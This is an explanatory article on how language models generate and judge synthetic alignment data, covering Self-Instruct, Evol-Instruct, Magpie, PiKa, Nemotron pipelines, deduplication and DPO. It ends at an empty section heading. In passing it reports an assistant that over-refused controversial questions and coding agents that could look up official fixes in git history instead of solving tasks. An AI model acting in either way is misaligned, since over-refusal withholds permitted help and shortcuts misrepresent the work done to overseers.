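# Synthetic data for aligning language models, and the open release of the pipelines that make it

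## What alignment data is and how language models came to write it

Alignment data is the set of examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions, gives answers people prefer and keeps to certain rules. In early 2022, the best-known alignment data came from paid human contractors. Language models now write most alignment data and often grade it as well. Training examples are called synthetic data when a model, rather than a person, produced their prompts, answers or labels. The American chip maker NVIDIA made this change unusually visible in June 2024 with the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, which described a large model whose alignment data was almost entirely synthetic and explained how to produce that data.

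### What pre-training leaves out

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, they feed a neural network enormous amounts of writing and computer code. They adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. Nemotron-4 340B was pre-trained on 9 trillion tokens. A model at this stage, called a base model, holds a great deal of information about language and the world but doesn't reliably answer questions. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer or by more questions from the same exam, and a base model can continue a user's question either way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described this as a mismatch between the objective of predicting the next token on a web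 page and that of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi et al., 2022) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, on 119 standard language tasks. The model mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on past any natural end, scoring 6.8 on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference answers. Training it on about 52,000 instructions, with answers, that GPT-3 itself had generated raised the score to 39.9. This training added hardly any outside knowledge, so the model had mainly lacked the habit of responding to instructions. Part of the gain surely came from format, since an overlap measure gives a lower score when a model keeps writing after a correct answer.

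Post-training is all training after pre-training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it takes a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of labour, and that synthetic data is reducing the labour. One current sequence comes from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, follows that recipe through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning against a program that checks the model's answers.

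Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers to prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but developers often count errors only on the answer, so that it learns to respond to prompts rather than to write them. Example answers show the model what to produce, but not what to avoid or how much better one acceptable answer is than another.

Preference tuning supplies that contrast. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjust the assistant towards answers with a high predicted score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring each as a ratio to the probability that a frozen reference copy of the model gives the same answer.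 Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a program that applies a fixed rule to decide whether the answer is right.

### The examples themselves

SFT requires prompts paired with answers. For example, the prompt might be "Explain in two sentences why bread dough rises", and the answer might be "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Stretchy gluten traps the gas, so the dough swells."

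Preference tuning needs preference pairs, each of which is one prompt with two answers, the better one marked. For the bread prompt, the chosen answer could be the one above, and the rejected answer could be a friendly, accurate explanation that was ranked lower because it runs to three paragraphs instead of two sentences. A rejected answer doesn't have to contain anything false, since the pair records only that a person or model ranked it lower.

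Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs prompts with checkable solutions. For example, a dataset might store the question "A baker uses 350 grams of flour for each loaf. How much flour do 12 loaves need?" with the number 4,200 but no written response. The model in training generates its own attempts, and a program compares the final number in each with the stored one. A program can also check formatting instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs. The RLVR data in *OLMo-Detect* combines two collections of mathematics problems with prompts that include such formatting instructions.

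A person or a model can supply each part of these examples, so an example can be partly synthetic. A common mixture combines a real customer's question with two machine-written answers and a human verdict.

### Two senses of alignment

Researchers in this field use the word "alignment" in two senses and often shift between them. In the more modest sense, alignment makes a model useful to its user. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a recent programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses the word this way when it describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as the stage that aligns a base model's abilities with complex human instructions. The other sense concerns a model's dispositions, above all honesty and an unwillingness to cause harm. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic pursued this second kind of alignment by training an assistant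 to refuse harmful requests and explain why. Ouyang and colleagues wanted both kinds, and adopted the phrase "helpful, honest and harmless" from earlier work.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Bai and colleagues noted that an assistant that replied "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but useless. They reported that an earlier assistant of theirs often refused controversial questions because the crowdworkers who rated its answers had rewarded evasion.

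The same pipeline nonetheless produces data for both. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes prompts that request essays and Python code, which serve helpfulness. The developers also generated questions that a model cannot answer without internet access and paired them with refusals, to discourage the model from making up answers. They kept potentially unsafe user requests in the preference data so that training could contrast safe responses with unsafe ones.

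Alignment data also reflects the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have matched the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and disclaimed any broader notion of "human values". The same caveat applies to synthetic labels, but the group is harder to identify, since it consists of whoever shaped the judging model and whoever wrote its instructions.

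### From contractors to generators, 2022 to 2024

For InstructGPT, the model family that Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, OpenAI hired 40 contractors. They wrote answers to many of about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers to 33,000. Another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, were used for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to that of the raw GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so a modest amount of the right data more than made up for a hundredfold difference in size. Language models already wrote part of this data, since OpenAI's own systems generated the answers that the contractors ranked.

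Such data was expensive, and Wang and colleagues also objected that people who write instructions tend to come up with familiar tasks. They had GPT-3 generate 52,000 instructions from 175 human-written tasks. GPT-3 tuned on the results scored 39.9 on the standard tasks, against 40.8 for an early InstructGPT. Yet when one of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples, only 54% were valid in every part. Most of the faulty ones still had the right form, which seems to be enough to teach a model what form an answer should take, if not how to make it correct.

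In the same month, December 2022, Bai and colleagues had a model compare pairs of answers for harmlessness using a list of roughly ten written principles, while humans still supplied the labels for helpfulness. They wanted to be able to change the objective quickly, without a new round of human labelling. They also wanted the objective written in a form anyone could read, because nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of individual verdicts. They conceded that automating supervision could obscure how decisions come about.

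Cost fell sharply in March 2023. For *Alpaca*, a Stanford project, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) paid under $500 for 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and less than $100 to tune a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on them. This was strong evidence that a university group could afford such work. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The near-tie is weak evidence of equal quality, because five student authors did the judging and the requests were single-turn.

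Tsinghua University and its partners then built two datasets meant to cover a wide range of content. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented UltraChat, about 1.5 million conversations in which one instance of ChatGPT played the user and another the assistant. The team used no human queries and chose in advance what the data would cover, using lists of topics, things and text types. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach to preference data. Human preference datasets were either small or confined to particular tasks, so the team collected some 256,000 answers from 17 models and had GPT-4 score every one. They argued that machine feedback costs less to expand and improves as the judging models do.

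NVIDIA's developers gave the same reasons a year later: human data was slow and costly to collect, and synthetic prompts let them control the mix of tasks and topics. They borrowed the topic-list approach from UltraChat. They used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, and their pipeline synthesized over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference tuning. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* stood out because it stated the synthetic share for a large commercial model and published the method, though none of the techniques was new by then.

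| Work | Prompts | Answers | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Customers and contractors | Contractors; models for the rankings | Contractors |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3, from 175 human tasks | GPT-3 | None |
| Bai and colleagues | For harmlessness, partly crowdworkers | The model in training | A model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness |
| Taori and colleagues, Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from the same 175 tasks | text-davinci-003 | None |
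| Ding and colleagues, UltraChat | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | None |
| Cui and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Six public datasets | 17 models | GPT-4 |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | Mostly models, plus real user requests | Several models | Known solutions, checking programs, an LLM judge, a reward model |

The practice has since become routine. For each user request, Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers use their strongest in-house models to generate several candidate answers, and a model trained to judge them compares every pair.

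### Self-generated data and teacher data

Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on data that GPT-3 itself had generated, whereas Alpaca was trained on data from a different, stronger model. In the second arrangement, the model that generates the data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. Training a student to imitate a teacher is called distillation.

Self-generated data is limited to what a model can already produce, though filters and outside checks can pick out its better attempts. A teacher model can supply answers that the student could not have written. The student also picks up the teacher's style. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were shorter than ChatGPT's, like those of its teacher, text-davinci-003. The teacher's owner may also restrict how its output is used. OpenAI's terms of use forbade using its models' output to develop competing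 models, which was one reason the Stanford team barred commercial use of Alpaca. NVIDIA's licence for Nemotron-4 340B, by contrast, permits use of the model's outputs, and the company promoted the model as a generator of training data for smaller ones.

NVIDIA first generated its data with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a permissively licensed model from the French company Mistral, and later replaced it with an intermediate version of Nemotron, so its work does not fit neatly into either category.

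### Open weights, open data, open pipelines

Developers who call a model "open" may have published different things. Open weights means anyone can download, run and modify the trained model. Open data means outsiders can read the examples it was trained on. An open pipeline gives them the seeds, generating prompts, filters, judges and code needed to produce such examples. Bengio and colleagues point out that most models described as open source are only open-weight, because their training code and datasets stay private.

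Developers can release any of the three without the others. Taori and colleagues released Alpaca's data and recipe immediately, but held back the weights while they sought guidance from Meta. *Mini-Giants*, a survey of small language models (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), lists the parts separately and shows that ChatGLM-6B, from Tsinghua, came with training code but no training data. It has a separate column for licences, since a published model may still be closed to commercial users, as Alpaca was.

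For Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA released the weights, the reward model, training code, the prompts used to generate synthetic data, and a preference dataset of 10,000 human-annotated examples. The model's technical report does not list the synthetic examples among the releases. An outsider could therefore run the same pipeline but would get different data.

### One pipeline from end to end

Suppose a team wants an assistant that is good at household budgeting. The team starts with seeds, which are topics such as rent, debt and saving for a car, perhaps along with a few dozen requests that people have written. A generator model turns each topic into many prompts and then makes them more specific, so that "How do I save money?" becomes a question from a couple with two incomes and a loan. The same model or another then writes answers, often several per prompt.

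Next, simple code filters out near-duplicates and broken text, and a reward model can remove answers that score below a threshold. If several answers to a prompt remain, an LLM judge or a reward model marks one as chosen and another as rejected. If the prompt has a definite solution, such as the monthly payment on the loan, a program checks the answers instead.

The team then uses the single good answers for supervised fine-tuning, the pairs for preference tuning, and the problems with known solutions for reinforcement learning. People have written very few of these examples. They have worked instead on the seeds, the instructions to the generator and the judge, and the threshold, and a mistake in any of those can recur in thousands of examples.

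## Generating prompts, answers and dialogues

Varied prompts are hard to generate because a language model writes likely text. If a developer sends a model the same request for "an interesting question" a thousand times, many of the questions will be nearly identical. Most methods for generating prompts therefore vary the model's input, giving it different examples, topics, documents or imaginary users each time.

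### Growing a few tasks into many

Self-Instruct, by Wang and colleagues, expands a pool of tasks that starts with 175 written by people. In each round, a program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones. GPT-3 then identifies the classification tasks, which have only a few possible answers. For other tasks, it writes an input and then the output. That order produced unbalanced data for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences as inputs. For classification tasks, it therefore chooses the label first and then writes an input to match.

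Code then filters the results. A new instruction enters the pool only if its similarity to every instruction in it is below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process, and examples that pair one input with conflicting outputs. Instructions that pass can serve as examples in later rounds.

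The weakness of this loop was that GPT-3 was far better at writing tasks than at completing them. When the team checked its data by hand, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. The tasks were also simple, with instructions averaging 16 words.

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method for making such prompts harder. A model rewrites an existing prompt using one of six operations, chosen at random. Five make the prompt harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general terms with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or attaching complicated input such as structured data. The sixth produces a new, rarer prompt in the same domain. The team instructed the rewriter to make prompts only "a bit harder" and add at most 10 to 20 words, because it feared that a model trained on a dataset full of extremely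 complex prompts would generalise badly. Four rounds with ChatGPT produced 250,000 examples from Alpaca's 52,000.

The pipeline discards a rewrite if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original prompt, or if it contains phrases such as "given prompt" copied from the rewriting instructions. It also discards a rewrite if the answer to it contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, a sign that the model had trouble answering. After discarding a rewrite, the pipeline returns the original prompt to the pool for another attempt.

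To test the data, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 of the examples and compared it with Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on 70,000 conversations shared by real users. Human judges gave the new model a win rate 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on the team's own test of 218 prompts, but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test of 80. The team had designed its test to include more difficult prompts, like those Evol-Instruct produces, so the smaller margin is the safer estimate.

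### Topic trees, keywords and format rules

Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct start from example tasks, so the range of their output depends heavily on what those tasks cover. NVIDIA's developers instead planned the range in advance. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, they had Mixtral list broad "macro-topics" covering daily life, the world and science, and then subtopics for each. Topics that people collected by hand brought the total to 3,000.

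The generator wrote questions about each topic, but the first versions were usually very short, so it was then prompted to expand each one to between two and four sentences by adding background, changing the style or requesting more detail on some point. Writing tasks went through the same two steps, except that the generator also received a document type, such as a newsletter or an essay. For questions about a given text, the generator received a web page from the public C4 collection and wrote a task to go with it.

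For mathematics and programming, the developers needed topics more specific than "algebra" or "loops". They had the generator identify Wikipedia entries about mathematics or Python, extracted frequent Python keywords from their pre-training data, and added mathematical terms by hand. This produced about 12,000 Python keywords and 17,000 mathematical ones, and the generator wrote problems for each. The developers used separate prompts to request Python problems at beginner, intermediate and advanced level.

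Finally, the developers used templates to add format instructions, such as "Your response should have three paragraphs," to random synthetic prompts. Some of these instructions applied to every later answer in the conversation, and others asked for a revision of the previous answer. This is an easy way to produce prompts whose answers can be checked. However, the templates came from the paper that introduced IFEval, the benchmark the developers then used to measure instruction following. The finished model's score of 79.9% on IFEval is probably due in part to training on the same kinds of instruction.

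The developers mixed in real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and compared them with the synthetic prompts. Mixtral answered both sets, and NVIDIA's reward model scored the answers for helpfulness. The answers to real prompts scored lower on average. Since simple requests are easier to answer helpfully, the developers concluded that real prompts are harder and more complex.

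That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Mixtral wrote the synthetic prompts, so they may favour subjects it handles well. Real users also send vague or unsafe requests, and answers to those can score badly for reasons other than difficulty. *WizardLM* describes real users' prompts as mostly easy or moderate, but it compared them with prompts that a model had deliberately made harder. The two findings are compatible if ordinary generation produces easier prompts than people write and repeated rewriting produces harder ones.

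### Prompts from an almost empty template

*MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses no seeds or generation prompts. It relies on the chat template, the fixed format in which an assistant model receives conversations. Special markers show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's begins. Normally, software places the user's question between the two markers for the user's turn. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct, Meta's open-weight assistant, only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continued by writing a user's question. They then submitted that question in the normal way and recorded the answer.

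Magpie takes very little compute. On four GPUs, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 wrote 3 million questions in about an hour and a half and answered them in another 50 hours. It is not entirely clear why Magpie works even on models whose developers counted errors only on the answers during training, since such models get no direct practice in writing questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models have implicitly memorised what users' questions look like, but leave the matter for future research.

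Magpie needs a model whose raw input the developer controls, which in practice means one with open weights. The developer also gives up control over the content of the prompts. More than half of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama were requests for information. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, can restore some control by telling the model that it is, for instance, a mathematics assistant or that it answers in Chinese.

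### Personas and the case for fewer, harder prompts

Another way to vary the output is to ask the generator for a request that a particular persona might make. A persona is a short description of a person, such as a hospital pharmacist or a railway historian. The best-known collection is Persona Hub from Tencent AI Lab. *Polypersona* (2025), which used it to simulate survey answers, describes it as a billion personas drawn from web data. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists only 200,000 personas in the public Persona Hub file, and 1 million in NVIDIA's collection of American personas.

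*DeepPersona* (2025) argues that synthetic personas often lack the depth and diversity of real people. This matters a great deal when simulating a population, but personas used to generate prompts may need much less detail, perhaps only enough to move the model to a different subject and vocabulary.

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) argued that alignment datasets can be much smaller if the prompts are harder. To generate each prompt, they gave GPT-4o a different persona from Persona Hub, and they kept the prompts that were challenging, safe and informative. GPT-4o then wrote several answers to each, and a reward model picked the best. The resulting dataset had 30,000 examples. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of its prompts at 7.39 out of ten on average, compared with 2.65 for the 300,000 examples of Magpie-Pro, the set generated with the larger Llama. A typical Magpie-Pro prompt asks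 for a poem about the ocean, while one from PiKa asks how sanctions and oil prices affected Russian inflation in 2015.

The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model on each dataset and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 user requests with answers from GPT-4-Turbo. After a correction for answer length, the PiKa model won 32.8% of comparisons and the Magpie-Pro model 24.1%. Meta's own assistant, trained from the same base model on more than 10 million examples, won 28.4%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 more demanding requests, the win rates were 33.5% for PiKa, 23.9% for Magpie-Pro and 24.5% for Meta's assistant.

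Experiments with 10,000 examples each help to explain the gain:

| Version of the dataset | Mean prompt difficulty | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PiKa with GPT-4o | 7.39 | 31.0% |
| Prompts rewritten to be easier | 3.64 | 24.4% |
| Prompts rewritten to be easier still | 2.91 | 21.9% |
| Prompts generated without personas | 3.11 | 13.8% |
| Llama-3-70B in place of GPT-4o | 7.39 | 14.6% |

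Making the prompts easier while keeping their topics lowered the model's score by nine points, which is good evidence that difficulty matters. Variety seems to matter about as much. Prompts generated without personas were roughly as hard as the easiest rewrites, yet the model trained on them did eight points worse. Most of these prompts were near-copies of one another. The team measured this by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finding the distance to its nearest neighbour. The average distance was 0.02 without personas and 0.50 with them.

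In the experiment with Llama-3-70B, the prompts were just as hard, but the quality rating of the answers fell from 9.6 to 7.0 and the advantage disappeared. Magpie-Pro's answers came from the same model, so much of PiKa's lead over Magpie-Pro must reflect PiKa's stronger teacher. PiKa is also less varied than Magpie-Pro by the embedding measure (0.50 against 0.60), although Yin and colleagues call the two comparable. It contains no mathematics or code data, and the model trained on it scored 53% on a test of school mathematics, against 72% for Meta's assistant. The case for small, hard datasets is therefore strong for conversation and general knowledge, provided the teacher can answer the questions, but it is untested for much else.

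### Why variety is the hard part

A developer can make a prompt more difficult by telling the generator to add a constraint, which it usually will. Variety is harder to request because it depends on the whole dataset, and the generator writes each batch without access to the rest. NVIDIA repeatedly asks for output "as diverse as possible" in its generating prompts, but this can only vary the items within one list, so variety between lists has to come from the seeds.

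Developers can also raise the temperature setting, which makes the model choose less likely words more often. This produces more unusual prompts but also more nonsense, so *Genetic Instruct* (Majumdar, Noroozi and colleagues, 2024) used a higher temperature for writing coding questions than for solving them. Even so, Xu and colleagues observe that synthetic data tends to become less varied as a dataset grows.

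Measuring variety is difficult too. ROUGE-L detects shared wording but misses prompts that express the same meaning in different words. Embeddings catch more of these. Neither measure can detect a missing subject, because both compare the prompts only with each other. If no topic, keyword or persona leads to questions about caring for an elderly parent, the dataset can still look varied. Developers can find such gaps by comparing the prompts with real users' requests, which is one reason they still collect those requests.

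### Answers and dialogues

The simplest way to get an answer is to send the prompt to an assistant model. Conversations are harder because someone has to write the user's later messages. For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA's developers had one model play both parts over three turns, each consisting of a user message and a reply. When writing as the user, the model received the conversation so far and one of three instructions. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* says these define "user personalities", but they vary only modestly: one asks for a follow-up question, another for a complex one, and the third for a critical, concise one with "a real-life tone".

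A model trained to be an assistant is unnaturally polite when it writes the user's messages, so the developers deleted phrases such as "Thank you for..." from them. Xu and colleagues had a related problem when they extended Magpie to longer conversations by adding another user marker after each answer. The smaller Llama sometimes stopped writing as the user, so they added a system prompt to keep it in the user's role.

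NVIDIA's reward model then scored each dialogue, and the developers dropped those below a threshold. (The next section explains how reward models assign scores.) The comparison with real prompts reveals a side effect of using a fixed threshold. If answers to difficult prompts score lower on average, the filter will remove a larger share of the difficult dialogues, including some with good answers. Xu and colleagues offer a partial alternative, which is to compare each answer's score with that of the untrained base model's answer to the same prompt. An answer to a hard question can then rank well if it is a large improvement, even if its absolute score is mediocre.

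### Code by mutation and crossover

For programming, NVIDIA combined Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct in a method called Genetic Instruct. Majumdar and colleagues started with 512 questions in the style of job interviews. At each step, the program applies one of two operations. Mutation rewrites one question to make it harder, for example by adding a constraint or requiring a faster solution. Crossover shows the model three questions and asks for up to 20 new ones. A model then writes a solution to each new question, a parser checks the code's Python syntax, and an LLM judge decides whether the solution looks correct. If the solution passes both checks, the question joins the pool. The program grows 20 of these pools, called "colonies", in parallel from the same seeds, then merges them.

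Nemotron-4's developers kept about 800,000 examples from this process after removing duplicates and poor samples. They trained the model on code alone before a general mixture, because learning several behaviours at once had caused conflicts between them. The code stage raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 57.3% to 70.7%.

In the later paper, Majumdar and colleagues generated over 7.5 million examples and compared methods using the same base model and generator. With 4 million examples each, crossover alone averaged 66.8% on four coding tests, mutation alone 66.6%, and the two combined 68.0%. Combining them gave a small but real gain, and scores levelled off after about 6 million examples. The choice of generator made a larger difference, and a small model that is good at code can evidently produce better training data than a larger one that isn't.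 Data from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model gave 66.5%, close to the 66.9% from its 32-billion-parameter model, while data from Mixtral-8x7B gave only 56.5%.

None of these checks runs the program. The team thought running the code would be ideal but often impractical, because it may need missing libraries or belong to a larger project. In the main experiments, the same model wrote the questions, solved them and judged the solutions, so it could repeat a misunderstanding from the first step in the other two.

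*OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) shows how one faulty instruction can affect a large dataset. Its developers used Genetic Instruct to generate nearly 9 million questions and kept about 5 million. They discarded every question containing Python code because these questions were unusually noisy, and traced most of them to a single code-repair rewriting operation. The version of this operation that Majumdar and colleagues printed adds a deliberately wrong solution to the question "to increase misdirection".

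### NVIDIA's practice in 2026

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA built for long autonomous tasks such as writing software and searching the web. Other companies' open-weight models generated much of its fine-tuning data, with different models used for different subjects.

The chat data starts from real people's prompts in two public collections, LMArena and WildChat. GLM-5, a Chinese model, writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model selects the best. GLM-5 also plays the user, following hand-written conversation strategies such as asking for clarification, challenging an assumption or applying the answer to a new situation. Nemotron-4 used three short instructions instead. The developers also leave some weaker answers in the earlier turns and train the model only on the final answer, so it learns to continue well from a conversation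 that has gone slightly wrong without learning to make the mistakes itself.

For code, the developers collected problems from programming contest sites and had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B write out its reasoning and solutions. They then applied rejection sampling, drawing several attempts at each problem and keeping only those that passed a check. This left 1.2 million worked solutions in Python, 1.0 million in C++ and 1.3 million in which the model also uses tools.

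Rejection sampling works best where the check is strict. For a set of about 100,000 examples in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its chips, the developers compiled every candidate program, tested its numerical results, measured its speed, and kept the fastest correct one for each problem. Even with a strict check, problems that the teacher never solves produce no examples, so the data contains fewer examples at the level of difficulty where the student might have the most to learn.

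Training data for agents consists of trajectories, which record every command an agent issued and every result it received. To build prompts for search agents, the developers picked a well-connected entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and followed four to eight links at random. They then turned the chain into a question that an agent can answer only by finding each link. DeepSeek-V3.2 also carried out command-line tasks in a live environment, which produced about 370,000 conversations.

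For software repairs, two models attempted to resolve real problem reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Here the developers filtered for conduct as well as results, because an agent can complete a task in ways that a student should not imitate. Their program rejects a trajectory if the agent

- keeps editing and testing, or undoing its own edits, without getting closer to a solution;
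- spends most of its turns reading files and hardly ever makes a change;
- sends too many malformed tool calls;
- edits the code but never runs a test;
- leaves debugging commands in the finished work, or fails to submit it properly.

The program also excludes any trajectory that uses certain commands of git, the tool that records a project's history. In its account of reinforcement learning, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* explains that a project's history or online copy can contain the official fix, which an agent could look up instead of solving the problem itself.

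Such rules are crude, and could reject a trajectory in which the model reads for a long time before changing one line, as a skilled programmer may do. But anyone can inspect them, whereas a reward model produces a single score without an explanation. Some filters have nothing to do with quality. NVIDIA kept only about 21,700 of the over 97,000 search trajectories in one public dataset after removing those whose sources weren't cleared for commercial use.

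### Removing duplicates and benchmark questions

Duplicates waste computing power and give the repeated examples more influence. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing text. To catch near-copies, developers set a maximum word overlap, as in Self-Instruct, or a minimum distance between embeddings. A strict limit also removes questions that look alike but have different answers, such as two arithmetic problems with different numbers, while a loose one lets paraphrases through.

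Benchmark questions in the generated data are a more serious problem. A generator may have been trained on a public test and can reproduce a question from it without anyone noticing. A student model trained on that question will score higher on the test without being any more capable. Removing such questions is called decontamination.

Majumdar and colleagues did this in two steps. They first used embeddings to find the test question most similar to each synthetic one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then judged whether the two were the same problem, ignoring changes of name and small changes in word order. It judged each pair twice, with the questions swapped the second time, because their order can affect the verdict. They removed the synthetic question if either verdict was yes.

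This catches paraphrases that a search for matching text would miss, but it can't remove a more general resemblance between training data and test. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives an example from pre-training. NVIDIA generated new questions from the practice questions published alongside many benchmarks, and kept the actual test questions out. In a trial, adding this data raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8% to 41.9%. Some of that gain may come from scientific knowledge and some from familiarity with the style of question, and it isn't possible to tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

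### One dialogue from topic to finished example

Suppose a team follows Nemotron-4's method and adds these later checks. The team starts with "Food and drinks", a sample topic in NVIDIA's generating prompt, and the model lists subtopics, including home preserving. The list will already favour subjects common in the model's training text, so jam is more likely to appear than fermented fish.

The generator writes "How do I make plum jam?" from this subtopic. The refinement pass turns it into a request from a beginner with two kilograms of plums and a three-litre pan, who wants to know how to divide the fruit and tell when the jam has set. Refinement can add details that contradict each other or that no real person would bother to type. A template then adds the instruction to answer in three paragraphs. The program picks such instructions at random, so some fit badly; this recipe, for example,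 might have been clearer as a numbered list.

The model's answer recommends two batches and explains how to test a spoonful of jam on a cold plate. It also gives jam's setting point as about 95°C, when it is about 105°C. The program that counts paragraphs finds three and passes the answer.

Now the model writes as the user. With the concise instruction, it writes "It's still runny this morning. What now?" With a different instruction, it might have written a long, grateful message or gone back to giving advice. In reply, the model suggests boiling the jam again with some lemon juice. In the third turn, the user asks how long the jars will keep, and the model answers. The conversation is plausible but tidier than most real ones, since this user never misunderstands anything or changes the subject.

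The reward model gives the dialogue a high score because it is clear, relevant and friendly. It may well miss the wrong temperature because it has no reference to check it against. Raising the threshold would not necessarily help, since a confidently worded wrong answer can score higher than a cautious correct one. The duplicate check finds another plum jam question, from the subtopic "seasonal fruit", and deletes one of the two. The benchmark check finds no match. If the dialogue with the wrong temperature is the one kept, the student trains on all three of its answers, including the one that gives 95°C.

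## Building preference pairs and judging them

Supervised fine-tuning on the plum jam dialogue gives the model no sign that the temperature is wrong. A preference pair could provide that sign by including a better answer for comparison. What the model learns from a pair depends on the training objective, how the developers obtained the two answers, and how they decided between them.

### What DPO rewards

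RLHF trains the assistant to earn a high score from a reward model, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that training directly on the pairs can serve the same objective. Their method, DPO, compares each answer's current probability with its probability before preference tuning:

s(y) = log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

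Here x is the prompt and y is an answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. At first s(y) is zero. It becomes positive if training makes the answer more likely and negative if training makes it less likely. Training tries to minimise a number called the loss, which for one pair is

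L = −log σ( β [ s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ] )

The chosen answer is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. Developers average this loss over all their pairs.

DPO rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring each against its own starting probability. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

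The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, which assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r and that the probability of someone preferring y⁺ to y⁻ is σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ). The RLHF objective is maximized when the assistant's probability for an answer is π₀(y|x) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z(x). Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would require summing over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β s(y) + β log Z(x). Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving only the terms in the DPO loss. No separate reward model is needed, because the assistant's own probabilities define an implicit reward.

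Because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, it can fall even while both become less likely. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes this happening even when the chosen answers were good. It also reports that long DPO runs tended to overfit, improving on one benchmark while getting worse on others. NVIDIA added a small SFT term that directly rewards the chosen answer. Where no known solution was available, it also used its reward model to select pairs with high-quality chosen answers. This left 160,000 examples.

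Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, attribute part of the problem to DPO penalising every token of a rejected answer. A solution with one wrong number may contain several lines of correct arithmetic, and DPO makes those less likely too. Before training, their method estimates which token penalties would also work against the chosen answers, and reduces them. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained with about 209,000 preference pairs, it beat standard DPO by an average of 0.97 points across 11 benchmarks.

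### Drawing the candidate answers

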